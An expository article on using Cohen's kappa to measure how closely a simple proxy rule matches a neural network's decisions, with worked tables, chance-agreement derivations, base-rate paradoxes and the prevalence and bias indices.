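# Cohen's kappa as a measure of agreement between a model's decisions and a proxy rule

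## Comparing a network's decisions with a simple rule

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of categorical decisions. It corrects the share of cases on which the two sets match for the matches expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for pairs of human judges. Researchers now also use it to compare the decisions of a neural network, a program that has learned a task from examples, with those of a simple rule written to describe the network's behaviour.

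People want such rules because a network's inner workings are hard to read. Running a classifier (a program that assigns each input to a class) on an image shows only how it labels that image. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) describes three decades of algorithms that extract rules covering many inputs at once. In that paper, a single counterexample refutes a rule. Counting matches allows exceptions, so a rule can fail on some inputs and still describe most of what the network does.

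### From an explanation to a rule

An explanation of a classifier may be a single sentence, such as "it flags an image when a watermark is present." *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real example, a classifier trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs that relied heavily on a source tag in the corner of the picture to output "horse". About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

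That classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type, and a deep neural network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider instead. But deep networks can rely on watermarks too. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a version of VGG16, a well-known image network, that uses Chinese-character watermarks to predict the class "carton".

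To check the one-sentence explanation, someone turns it into a procedure that outputs "yes" if an image has a watermark and "no" if it does not. They run the procedure and the network on the same images and count the matches. The procedure is a *proxy rule*, a simple, fully stated procedure meant to give the same decisions as the network. "Fully stated" means that two people who apply the rule to the same image must get the same answer, without looking at the network's output. A proxy rule taken from an explanation of what the network relies on is an *explanation-derived rule*.

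A proxy rule can also be fitted to the model's decisions. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) describes the usual method, which is to train a small, readable model on the complex model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. Some agreement on the training inputs is expected because the fitting procedure searches for it, whereas a rule that someone writes from an explanation alone has not been fitted to those predictions.

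Writing the rule down also makes the explanation more demanding, because "yes if there is a watermark, otherwise no" rules out any other influence, while "the network relies on watermarks" does not. Hinns and Martens (2025) illustrate the difference in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. They took photographs of horses and zebras, put watermarks on a varying share of the training zebras, and trained a network on each version. Once 15% of the zebras carried a watermark, their analysis of which image regions influenced the output clearly detected it. Yet features such as the eyes still ranked high, and accuracy on unmarked test images stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. A network came to use the watermark alone only under heavier watermarking.

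So several of these networks relied on the watermark, but the rule "zebra if there is a watermark, otherwise horse" fully described only the most extreme one. When a rule derived from an explanation matches a network's decisions poorly, the explanation may be false, or it may be true and the rule may be stronger than the explanation supports.

### Matching the network and matching the truth

Suppose someone gives that most extreme network a photograph of a zebra with no watermark. The network and the watermark rule both give "horse", so they agree even though both are wrong.

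*Fidelity* is how closely a rule, or any simpler model, agrees with the network, and *accuracy* is agreement with the true labels. An unmarked zebra that both the rule and the network label a horse raises the rule's fidelity and lowers the accuracy of both. Hinns and Martens' network scored 50% on test images without watermarks, because it labelled every one a horse, and 100% on a test set in which the zebras carried watermarks. A rule that copied the network perfectly would get the same two scores, with perfect fidelity on both sets.

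In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, Artstein and Poesio similarly warn that two human observers of an event may agree because they share a prejudice, and both be objectively wrong.

Fidelity and accuracy can differ widely. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then trained a linear model to copy the network. Because the task was to predict amounts rather than labels, Eshbaugh measured both fidelity and accuracy with R², the share of variation that a model accounts for. The copy reached an R² of 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the true costs. Against the true costs, the network reached 0.87 and a linear model trained directly on the data reached 0.78. The copy therefore predicted costs less accurately than a model of the same form trained without the network.

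Fidelity matters to someone who wants to understand the network, and accuracy matters to someone who wants a readable replacement for it. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) reports this division in the literature on rule extraction. Kappa between a network and a rule measures external fidelity, a narrower term the paper uses for the match between a surrogate's predictions and the original model's. The paper cautions that such a match does not guarantee that the two reach their predictions in the same way.

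### A table of 1,000 images

In a hypothetical example, a network screens 1,000 images and flags some of them. One proposed explanation is that it flags an image when a watermark is present. Someone writes a rule that flags every image with a watermark and runs it on the same 1,000 images. A decision of "yes" means flagging the image.

| | Rule: yes | Rule: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network: yes** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
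| **Network: no** | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| **Total** | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The network and the rule agree in flagging 60 images. The network alone flags 40 images without a watermark, and the rule alone flags another 60 with one. Neither flags the remaining 840.

The totals give the *base rates*, that is, how often the network or the rule gives a particular decision. The network's base rate for "yes" is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, and the rule's is 12%. *Raw agreement*, written p_o, is the share of inputs on which the network and the rule give the same decision:

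p_o = (60 + 840) / 1,000 = 0.90

This calculation uses no true labels, so anyone who can run the network can measure a rule's fidelity on unlabelled images. But the network could be wrong about images in any of the table's four cells, so 0.90 does not measure accuracy.

It is harder to judge whether 0.90 is good. The rule matches the network on nine images in ten, but 840 of the 900 matches are images that neither of them flagged. The rule flagged 60 of the 100 images that the network flagged, and half of the rule's flags were on images that the network did not flag.

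Raw agreement alone is not enough, because chance could produce some or all of it. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects even though their ratings are statistically independent. Artstein and Poesio add that raw percentages are not comparable between studies, because they tend to rise when there are fewer categories or when one category is much more common than the rest. To judge the 0.90, one needs to know how often two unrelated sets of decisions with the same base rates would agree.

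### Where kappa comes from

Researchers who worked with human judges met this problem long before those who study networks. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, describe the most primitive approach as computing the proportion of cases on which two raters agreed. In 1955 William Scott published an index, now called Scott's pi, that corrects this proportion for chance. Cohen extended the idea in 1960. He assumed that two raters work independently and place each subject in exactly one of a fixed set of categories. The categories are nominal, which means that they have no order, as with diagnoses of different illnesses.

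Scott and Cohen defined chance agreement differently. Scott assumed that both judges share one distribution of categories, while Cohen gave each judge a separate one. Cohen's choice seems more natural for comparing a network with a rule, since there is no reason to expect a watermark detector to flag the same number of images as the network does.

Kappa was long used in content analysis and medicine before it reached computing. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, credit Jean Carletta with bringing it to computational linguists in 1996. The field relied on people to label stretches of dialogue by hand, and Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, complained that research groups were reporting the reliability of these labels in four different ways, none of which allowed for chance. Carletta's proposal to use kappa caught on quickly. The name can mislead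 readers of the older papers, however, because the coefficient Carletta recommended as "kappa" was, as Artstein and Poesio point out, a generalisation of Scott's index and not Cohen's.

Kappa has several uses in machine learning that are easy to confuse. It is often used to score a model's accuracy against the true labels. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, object to this use because a worse classifier can receive a higher kappa when the classes are very unequal in size. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) compares two vision models and counts a match whenever both are right or both are wrong, whatever labels they gave. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with a simple rule, and accepts the rule as a faithful description of the model only if kappa is at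 least 0.8 and other conditions are met.

### When the judges are a network and a rule

The formula is the same for a network and a rule as for two people. People get tired, misread instructions and label the same case differently on different days, so some of the disagreement between them is noise. A rule always gives the same decision for the same input, and a trained classifier normally does too. Anyone who repeats the comparison on the same images will therefore find the same 100 mismatches shown in the table, and can examine each one to see what the rule left out. The counts could still differ on another 1,000 images.

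A rule is also easy to change. Its author can look at the 40 images that the rule missed, notice that many of them show a printed caption, for example, add "or a caption" to the rule and run it again within minutes. Agreement on these 1,000 images will probably rise, even if captions have nothing to do with the network's decisions on other images. Cohen designed kappa for raters who work independently, but an author who edits a rule while looking at the network's answers isn't independent of the network. The usual protection is to finalize the rule first and then measure agreement on inputs that weren't used to write it. Biloš and colleagues compute their kappa on such held-out data.

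The network and the rule also have unequal roles. The network's decisions are the standard, so every disagreement counts against the rule as a description of the network, even on images where the rule is right and the network is wrong. When two people label dialogue, neither is the standard, and a disagreement may come from a mistake by either person or from the instructions they received.

This kind of comparison has precedents among human judges. Di Eugenio and Glass mention the use of kappa in psychiatry to compare students' diagnoses with expert answers. Carletta considered a simplified coding scheme that researchers check against a better but more expensive method, which is close to the position of a proxy rule. Carletta advised keeping kappa but counting only the pairings that include the expert. With one network and one rule there is only one pairing, so this advice doesn't change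 the calculation.

Kappa does not distinguish the network's labels from the rule's. Swapping the two sets leaves its value unchanged, according to the documentation for `sklearn.metrics.cohen_kappa_score`, the kappa function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. In the table, the watermark rule catches 60 of the 100 images that the network flagged, misses the other 40, and wrongly flags 60 more. A rule that missed 60 and wrongly flagged 40, with the other two cells unchanged, would have the same kappa but would catch only 60 of the network's 120 flags.

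## How kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance

The watermark rule matches the network on 900 of the 1,000 images. Suppose another rule also flags 120 images but picks them independently of the network's decisions. The network flags 10% of all images, so it should flag about 10% of those 120, or 12. Of the 880 images the unrelated rule does not flag, the network should also not flag about 90%, or 792. The two would match on about 804 images.

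Written with shares instead of counts, this is the *chance agreement*, p_e. It is the agreement expected if the network and the rule kept their base rates but decided independently:

p_e = 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.012 + 0.792 = 0.804

The base rates are multiplied because the probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their separate probabilities.

Raw agreement is 0.90, which is 0.096 above chance agreement. The most it could have been above chance agreement is 1 − 0.804, or 0.196. Kappa is the first number divided by the second:

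κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.096 / 0.196 = 0.49

The watermark rule's agreement with the network is therefore about halfway between that of an unrelated rule with the same base rates and that of a perfect copy. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* quotes Cohen's description of kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration".

The division assumes that perfect agreement is possible, but these base rates make it impossible. The rule flags 120 images and the network flags 100, so they must differ on at least 20. Raw agreement therefore cannot exceed 0.98, and kappa cannot exceed 0.90. According to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), Cohen recommended dividing kappa by this maximum, and researchers have largely forgotten the advice. Following it would raise kappa from 0.49 to 0.55. But a rule that flags 20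 images too many fails to match the network on those images, and dividing by the maximum would remove the penalty for that.

### A rule that never flags anything

A constant rule gives the same decision on every input. Here is the table for the constant rule "always no" on the same 1,000 images:

| | Rule: yes | Rule: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network: yes** | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Network: no** | 0 | 900 | 900 |
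| **Total** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

This rule also matches the network on 900 images, so its raw agreement is 0.90, the same as the watermark rule's. Its chance agreement is 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, so its kappa is 0.

| | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark rule | 0.90 | 0.804 | 0.49 |
| Always no | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The watermark rule ties with "always no" in raw agreement because, compared with "always no", it gains a match on each of the 60 images that it flags along with the network and loses one on each of the 60 that it flags alone. An unrelated rule that flagged 120 images would gain only 12 matches and lose 108. The watermark rule has a higher kappa than such a rule because half of its flags match the network's, where one in ten would be expected by chance. "Always no" flags nothing, so all of its matches come from how often the network answers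 "no".

If the network had also answered "no" on every image, chance agreement would be 1 and kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

### Two other ways to write the formula

For two decisions, kappa can be calculated directly from the four cells of the table. Let a be the number of images that both flag (60), b the number that only the network flags (40), c the number that only the rule flags (60), and d the number that neither flags (840). Then

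κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

With the counts filled in, this is 2(50,400 − 2,400) / (88,000 + 108,000) = 96,000 / 196,000, or 0.49 again.

This form shows that kappa is positive when ad, the product of the two kinds of match, is larger than bc, the product of the two kinds of mismatch. Because d, the 840 images that neither flags, is multiplied by a, kappa could not be above zero if the network and the rule never flagged the same image, however large d was. For "always no", a and c are both 0, so both products are 0 whatever the network does.

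The other form uses disagreement:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement) = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

The watermark rule and the network disagree on 100 images. An unrelated rule with the same base rates would disagree with the network on 196 images on average, with 88 flagged only by the network and 108 only by the rule. Kappa is therefore 1 − 100/196, or 0.49. According to *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020), Cohen interpreted kappa this way, as the fraction of the disagreement expected by chance that does not occur.

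This is probably the most useful form for someone checking a proxy rule, because it shows how much each mismatch lowers kappa. With the base rates held fixed, one more mismatch lowers kappa by 1/196. The drop is larger when expected disagreement is small, as it is when one decision is rare.

### More than two classes

Many networks choose among more than two classes, but raw agreement is calculated the same way. To get chance agreement, we multiply the network's base rate for each class by the rule's base rate for that class and add up the products. *DecompileBench* (2025), a benchmark for programs that turn machine code back into source code, gives this general formula.

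Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information and checks. One person's totals are 46, 44 and 10, and the other's are 52, 32 and 16. They agree on 88 utterances. Chance agreement is 0.46 × 0.52 + 0.44 × 0.32 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.396, and kappa is 0.80.

The result depends on which classes are kept apart. Anyone can merge two of the three classes in this example and recalculate from the same 100 pairs of labels:

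| Classes | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement / request / check | 0.88 | 0.396 | 0.80 |
| Statement / request or check | 0.94 | 0.498 | 0.88 |
| Statement or request / check | 0.94 | 0.772 | 0.74 |

Either merger removes six disagreements and brings raw agreement to 0.94. Merging requests with checks leaves two classes of similar size, and kappa rises. Merging statements with requests puts most of the utterances in one class, so chance agreement is much higher and kappa falls.

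A study of firearms examiners shows the same effect on a larger scale. The examiners judged the same sets of bullets twice, and could answer "identification", "elimination" or one of three grades of "inconclusive". *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) reports the averages for bullets that did not match. Examiners repeated their earlier answer 63.4% of the time, against 55.8% expected by chance. With the three inconclusive grades pooled, the figures were 82.5% and 77.0%. Pooling raised raw agreement by 19 points, but it raised chance agreement by 21. Kappa calculated from these averages rises from 0.17 to 0.24, much less than the rise in raw agreement.

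A proxy rule often has fewer classes than the network it describes. For example, to compare a rule that separates dogs from cats with a network that names breeds, we first have to merge the breeds into dogs and cats. Merging can raise or lower kappa, so it is best to choose the classes before seeing its value.

Another problem is that defining the classes too finely can inflate kappa. In *PriorProof*, Somani (2026) asked mathematicians which proof in a pair took the less standard route, using 76 distinct pairs. Somani treated each choice as one of two options, and noted that using the proofs' identities as categories would make chance agreement artificially small and push kappa up toward raw agreement.

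Suppose two raters agree on 58 of the 76 pairs, a raw agreement of 0.76. If each rater picks each of the two options half the time, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.53. Suppose instead that every proof is its own category and that no proof appears in two pairs. Each rater then uses a category at most once, so the category's base rate for that rater is 1/76 or 0. Chance agreement falls to 0.01 and kappa rises to 0.76, although the raters agree no more often than before. Kappa rises because the calculation now allows for a rater looking at one pair and picking a proof from another, which is impossible. The same mistake is possible with a network that picks one item from each of many short lists.

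### What "chance" means

Chance agreement in kappa depends on how often each rater gives each answer. *Measurement in Health and Disease* discusses doctors who judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. If they had answered at random with equal probabilities, they would have agreed on 50% of cases, but if each had answered "appropriate" 80% of the time, still at random, they would have agreed on 68%. For the watermark rule and the network, chance agreement is 80.4%, because both usually answer "no".

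Artstein and Poesio describe an older coefficient, S, that treats all categories as equally likely. With two possible decisions, its chance agreement is always 0.50, so S would be 0.80 for both the watermark rule and "always no". Adding a category that neither the model nor the rule uses raises S. In the watermark example, a third, empty category would raise S to 0.85, while kappa would stay at 0.49 because a category with a base rate of 0 adds nothing to p_e.

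Descriptions of kappa often define chance agreement loosely. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), which uses kappa to compare predicted answers with true ones, defines p_e as the accuracy expected from "random guessing". A reader could easily take that to mean equal odds for every answer. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of hallucination in audio-language models, defines p_e more exactly as the agreement expected from the label proportions of both evaluators.

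If we write the watermark rule's 1,000 decisions on cards, 120 marked "yes" and 880 marked "no", then shuffle them and deal one to each image, the base rates stay the same but any connection between a decision and its image is lost. The shuffled cards match the network's decisions on 804 images on average. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) defines p_e in this way, as the probability that a shuffle assigns the right label by chance. Shuffling the cards for "always no" changes nothing because they are all identical, so they match on 900 images every time.

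### Uebersax's objection

Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, pointed out that p_e is the agreement that would occur if all raters decided at random. If they did, kappa would be zero, apart from sampling error. A kappa well above zero is evidence that they did not, but then p_e describes a situation known to be false, and it is unclear what the size of kappa means. AgreeStat goes further and argues that the expression for p_e has no particular meaning when ratings are not independent.

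Uebersax also showed that kappa depends on how raters decide. Suppose two doctors recognise 80% of cases with certainty and guess on the rest, diagnosing the illness as often as it occurs. Kappa is then 0.80. If instead each doctor has an 80% chance of diagnosing any case correctly, and half of the patients are ill, kappa is 0.36.

The objection looks even stronger for a network and a rule. Human raters sometimes guess, so it makes sense to ask how many of their matches were lucky. The watermark rule never guesses, and a trained classifier normally doesn't either, so none of their 900 matches is a lucky guess, even though 804 would be expected by chance.

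This means that kappa can't be read, as it often is, as the share of cases that raters know rather than guess. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* illustrates that reading with people who watch a light flash blue, red or green in known proportions and name the colours twice. Someone who can't see the colours and guesses in those proportions repeats their own answer 42% of the time. Someone who sees 80% of the flashes and guesses the rest repeats their answer about 88% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.8, the share of flashes they saw.

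Even among people, this works only if they guess in the right proportions. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, considered a rater who classifies 70% of cases consistently and guesses on the others. Kappa is 0.70 if the guesses are positive as often as the consistent answers are, 0.67 if the rater tosses a coin, and 0.78 if only one guess in six is positive. In real data from a pathologist who examined 70 prostate biopsies three times, kappa was 0.79. A model that estimated the guessing rate separately gave a consistent share of 0.65, but with a large standard error of 0.20.

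So a kappa of 0.49 does not mean that the watermark accounts for 49% of the network's decisions and that the network guesses the rest.

A good reply to the rest of the objection is that p_e can serve as a reference level without being a model of how anyone decided. The average over shuffles is 804 whether the real decisions came from guesswork, a fixed rule or a network with millions of parameters. So p_e has a definite meaning even when the decisions are strongly dependent, contrary to AgreeStat's claim. It measures how well a rule would do on average if it flagged this many images but had no connection to the network's choices. *On the Marginal Dependency of Cohen’s κ* similarly interprets kappa as agreement beyond what a statistical model, such as independence, would predict, and rejects reading it as a degree of agreement.

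A different question may need a different reference level. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether language models that judge the safety of AI agents change their verdicts when someone rewords the safety policy without changing its meaning. They compared the rate of changed verdicts with the rate when they reran the identical prompt. The rerun rate would be zero for a fixed rule and a classifier that always repeat their decisions, so subtracting it would not help distinguish the watermark rule from "always no".

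With this reply, 0 and 1 have clear meanings, and 0.49 correctly describes the share of mismatches expected by chance that the rule avoided. But the reply doesn't answer everything in Uebersax's paper. It doesn't establish whether 0.49 is good or bad, or identify the kind of rule that produced it. Uebersax pointed out that many different decision processes can produce the same kappa.

### Cohen's chance term and Scott's

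The reference level also depends on whose base rates are used. Cohen kept the network's 10% and the rule's 12% separate. Scott's pi pools them. Together, the network and the rule said "yes" 220 times in 2,000 decisions, which is 11%, so Scott's chance agreement is

0.11² + 0.89² = 0.0121 + 0.7921 = 0.8042

Scott's pi is then 0.4893 and Cohen's kappa is 0.4898, a difference too small to change anyone's conclusion. Artstein and Poesio show that pi is never higher than kappa, and that the two are equal when both sides have the same base rates.

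The gap is larger when the base rates are far apart. If a rule flags 500 of the 1,000 images, including all 100 that the network flags, raw agreement is 0.60. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.50, which gives a kappa of 0.20. Scott's is 0.58, which gives a pi of 0.05. For "always no", pi is −0.05, while kappa is exactly 0.

Some researchers object that, for a given raw agreement, kappa is higher when raters have different base rates, because the difference lowers p_e. Artstein and Poesio reply that raw agreement and chance agreement come from the same data, so neither can vary freely while the other stays fixed. They recommend choosing between Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa according to the study's purpose. Pi suits studies of whether any two raters following the same instructions would agree, while kappa measures chance agreement between the particular raters who produced the data.

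For one network and one rule, Cohen's version also gives every constant rule a kappa of exactly 0 whenever the network uses more than one class, which makes zero easy to interpret. But it allows for some of the disagreement that comes from unequal base rates, so both base rates should be reported next to kappa. A reader who saw only the 0.20 could not tell that the rule flagged five times as many images as the network.

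## How kappa behaves when one decision is rare

In the table of 1,000 images, the watermark rule says "yes" on 60% of the images that the network flags and "no" on 93.3% of the images that it doesn't flag. Even if both rates stay fixed, kappa can range from nearly zero to about 0.57, depending on the share of images that the network flags.

### One rule at three base rates

The middle row below repeats the counts from the worked example. The other rows show what the same rule would produce on 1,000 images if the network flagged half of them, or only 1%. Counts are rounded to whole images.

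| Network flags | Both yes | Network only | Rule only | Neither | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 200 | 33 | 467 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 60 | 40 | 60 | 840 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 66 | 924 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Raw agreement is an average of the rule's two rates, weighted by how often the network says "yes" and "no". This rule matches a larger share of the network's noes than of its yeses, so raw agreement rises toward 0.933 as noes become more common. But chance agreement rises faster, because two unrelated sets of decisions that are both nearly all "no" match on most images. From the top row to the bottom, raw agreement rises by 16 points and chance agreement by 42.

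The algebra shows why kappa barely moves at first and then drops. Let b be the network's base rate for "yes", s the share of its yeses that the rule matches, and t the share of its noes that the rule matches. The top of the kappa formula is then

p_o − p_e = 2b(1 − b)(s + t − 1)

For the watermark rule, s + t − 1 is always 0.533. The rest of kappa's numerator depends only on the network's base rate, b, and shrinks quickly as b approaches zero. The denominator, 1 − p_e, also shrinks but doesn't reach zero. The rule still flags about one in 15 of the images that the network doesn't flag, so an unrelated rule with the same base rates would always disagree with the network on at least 6% or 7% of images. As the network's base rate falls from 50% to 10%, the numerator and denominator shrink at almost the same rate, and kappa rises slightly, to about 0.57 at a base rate of 30%, before it starts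 to fall. Kappa falls sharply between 10% and 1%, because the numerator shrinks to about a ninth of its size and the denominator only to about two fifths.

When the network flags half of the images, 90% of the rule's flags are on images that the network also flags. That share falls to 50% when the network flags 10% of the images, and to 8% (6 flags out of 72) when it flags 1%. The rule falsely flags the same proportion of the network's unflagged images in each case, but as the network flags fewer images, there are more for the rule to flag falsely and fewer for it to flag correctly.

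Rarity alone doesn't lower kappa. A rule that catches 60% of the network's flags and flags nothing else has a kappa of 0.60 when the network flags 50% of cases and 0.75 when it flags 1%.

Raw agreement and kappa can also fall together. If the network flagged 90% of images, "no" would be the rare decision. The watermark rule's kappa would be only 0.21 and its raw agreement only 0.63, because the rule misses many of the images the network flags, and those would now be the majority.

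A low base rate also changes which of the rule's errors affect kappa most. In the bottom row, if the rule caught all ten of the network's flags, kappa would rise from 0.13 to 0.22. If it still missed four of the ten but made half as many false flags (33 instead of 66), kappa would rise to 0.23. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) describes the same imbalance in medical tests. In its example, a test is right 95% of the time for both healthy and ill people, and 1% of people are ill. Kappa between two readings of the test is 0.14. Near these values, one more percentage point of accuracy on healthy people raises kappa by about 0.026, while one more point on ill people raises it by 0.003. One more point of prevalence, the share of people who are ill, raises it by about 0.12.

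### High agreement with a low kappa

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. One is that kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high, when one answer makes up most of both raters' decisions.

Di Eugenio and Glass illustrate how a rare label affects kappa with two people who label 100 uses of the word "okay" and agree on 90. If the matches divide evenly between the two labels, kappa is 0.80. If all 90 matches are on one label, kappa is about −0.05. A sample of 10,000 with the same proportions would give the same values.

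Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one decision is rare. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes, an agreement of 88%. Both said "yes" for 52 eyes and "no" for one, and kappa was 0.18. In the paper's rearranged version, with 27 matching yeses and 26 matching noes, kappa was 0.77 at the same 88% agreement.

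The low kappa is reasonable because the examiners rarely agreed on a "no". At least one examiner said "no" for eight of the eyes, but both said it for only one of those eight. The data are good evidence that both examiners usually say "yes", but very little evidence that they can pick out the same exceptions. In the rearranged data, both say "no" for 26 of the 33 eyes that received at least one "no".

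*BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, reports an even more lopsided case. Two raters checked the question-and-answer pairs, and each approved 95% of them. They agreed on 90.4% of pairs, just below the 90.5% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.011. The paper identifies this as Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradox, but it still says that kappa cannot distinguish the raters' agreement from chance, and it doesn't claim high chance-corrected agreement.

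The kappa paradox can become an excuse for a poor result. *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise* (2026) compares a classifier of satellite images with reference data on where wheat grows. Agreement was 0.676, and kappa was 0.19. The paper attributes the low kappa partly to skewed classes, on the grounds that they lower the highest kappa a classifier can achieve, regardless of its quality. But skew alone doesn't lower that maximum. If the classifier and the reference data have the same base rates, a perfect match gives a kappa of 1 however rare one class is. Chance agreement here was about 0.60, so the classifier matched the reference data only about eight percentage points more often than unrelated decisions would have.

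### Higher kappa when base rates differ

The other paradox is that, for the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when two raters' base rates differ. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, gives two tables of 100 cases that show it. With a network and two possible rules in place of Gwet's human raters, the counts are:

| | Both yes | Network only | Rule only | Neither | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
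|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Rule B | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The network outputs "yes" 60 times in both rows, while rule A gives "yes" 70 times and rule B 30 times. Gwet argues that most researchers would expect more agreement from the pair with similar totals, and considers it a serious fault that kappa is lower for that pair.

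Hertzberg, Xu and Haber (2006), in *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*, propose a different coefficient but defend this part of kappa's behaviour. They argue that raters with different base rates are less likely to agree by chance, so any agreement they reach is more likely to have another cause.

The counts support kappa's ranking of rule B above rule A. When rule A says "yes", the network agrees 64% of the time, barely above the 60% of all cases in which the network says "yes". When rule B says "yes", the network agrees 83% of the time. When either rule says "no", the network agrees half of the time. Rule B says "yes" too rarely, but its decisions are a better guide to the network's. Raw agreement is 0.60 for both rules, and it would also be 0.60 for a rule that always said "yes".

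### The prevalence and bias indices

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993 that researchers report two further numbers with kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give the definitions. With a, b, c and d again standing for the four cells (both yes, network only, rule only and neither) and N for the number of cases, they are:

Prevalence index: PI = (a − d) / N

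Bias index: BI = (b − c) / N

The prevalence index is zero when the matches divide evenly between "yes" and "no". It approaches 1 when nearly all cases are "yes" matches and −1 when nearly all are "no" matches. The bias index is the difference between the two base rates, so it is zero when the network and the rule return "yes" equally often. For the watermark rule, the prevalence index is (60 − 840) / 1,000, or −0.78, and the bias index is (40 − 60) / 1,000, or −0.02.

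Together the two indices determine chance agreement:

p_e = (1 + PI² − BI²) / 2

Both paradoxes follow from this equation. For a given raw agreement, a prevalence index far from zero lowers kappa by raising chance agreement, while a bias index far from zero raises kappa by lowering chance agreement. For the watermark rule, chance agreement is (1 + 0.6084 − 0.0004) / 2 = 0.804, as before, and almost all of the excess over 0.50 comes from the prevalence index.

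Gwet's two tables differ in prevalence as well as bias. Rule A has a prevalence index of 0.30 and a bias index of −0.10, while rule B has a prevalence index of −0.10 and a bias index of 0.30. If rule B's 40 mismatches were split evenly, 20 each way, its kappa would be 0.19. So about half of the gap between rule A's kappa of 0.13 and rule B's 0.26 comes from the difference in prevalence.

Di Eugenio and Glass have a pair of tables that isolates bias. In both, two people agree on 40 cases of one label and 25 of the other, so the prevalence index is 0.15. The remaining 35 cases split 15 and 20 in one table, and 35 and 0 in the other. Kappa is 0.29 for the even split and 0.36 for the one-sided one. (The article prints 0.27 and 0.418, but those values don't follow from its counts.)

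Bias of this size occurs in AI research. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automated classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. On 2,034 cases involving one type of hint, they agreed 56.5% of the time and kappa was 0.06. In 883 cases the first classifier judged the reasoning faithful and the second did not, and the reverse happened only twice, so the bias index is 0.43. The index shows that the first classifier was much more lenient, whereas kappa alone would suggest that the two had almost nothing in common. The same pattern between a network and a rule would suggest that the rule's threshold needs adjusting, which is easier than fixing a rule that uses the wrong feature.

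The two indices are easy to calculate, but they don't replace the four counts. A reader who has the counts can calculate both indices and kappa, but can't recover the counts from those three values without knowing N.

### The dispute over base rates

Statisticians disagree about whether kappa's dependence on base rates is a flaw. Critics want a measure of agreement that describes the raters and so changes little when they judge a different set of cases. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) discusses how strongly kappa depends on the true prevalence of a condition. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (2018) concludes that kappa therefore cannot show how reproducible a diagnosis is in general, and that researchers should not report it alone.

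Gwet supports the criticism with a calculation in which two raters are each right on 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of cases, whatever the prevalence. Kappa is 0.64 when half of the cases are positive, 0.39 when 10% are, and 0.07 when 1% are. For a test that is right 95% of the time, Erdmann and colleagues find that kappa can range from 0.00 to 0.81, depending only on prevalence. Both calculations seem to show that kappa can change even when the raters stay the same.

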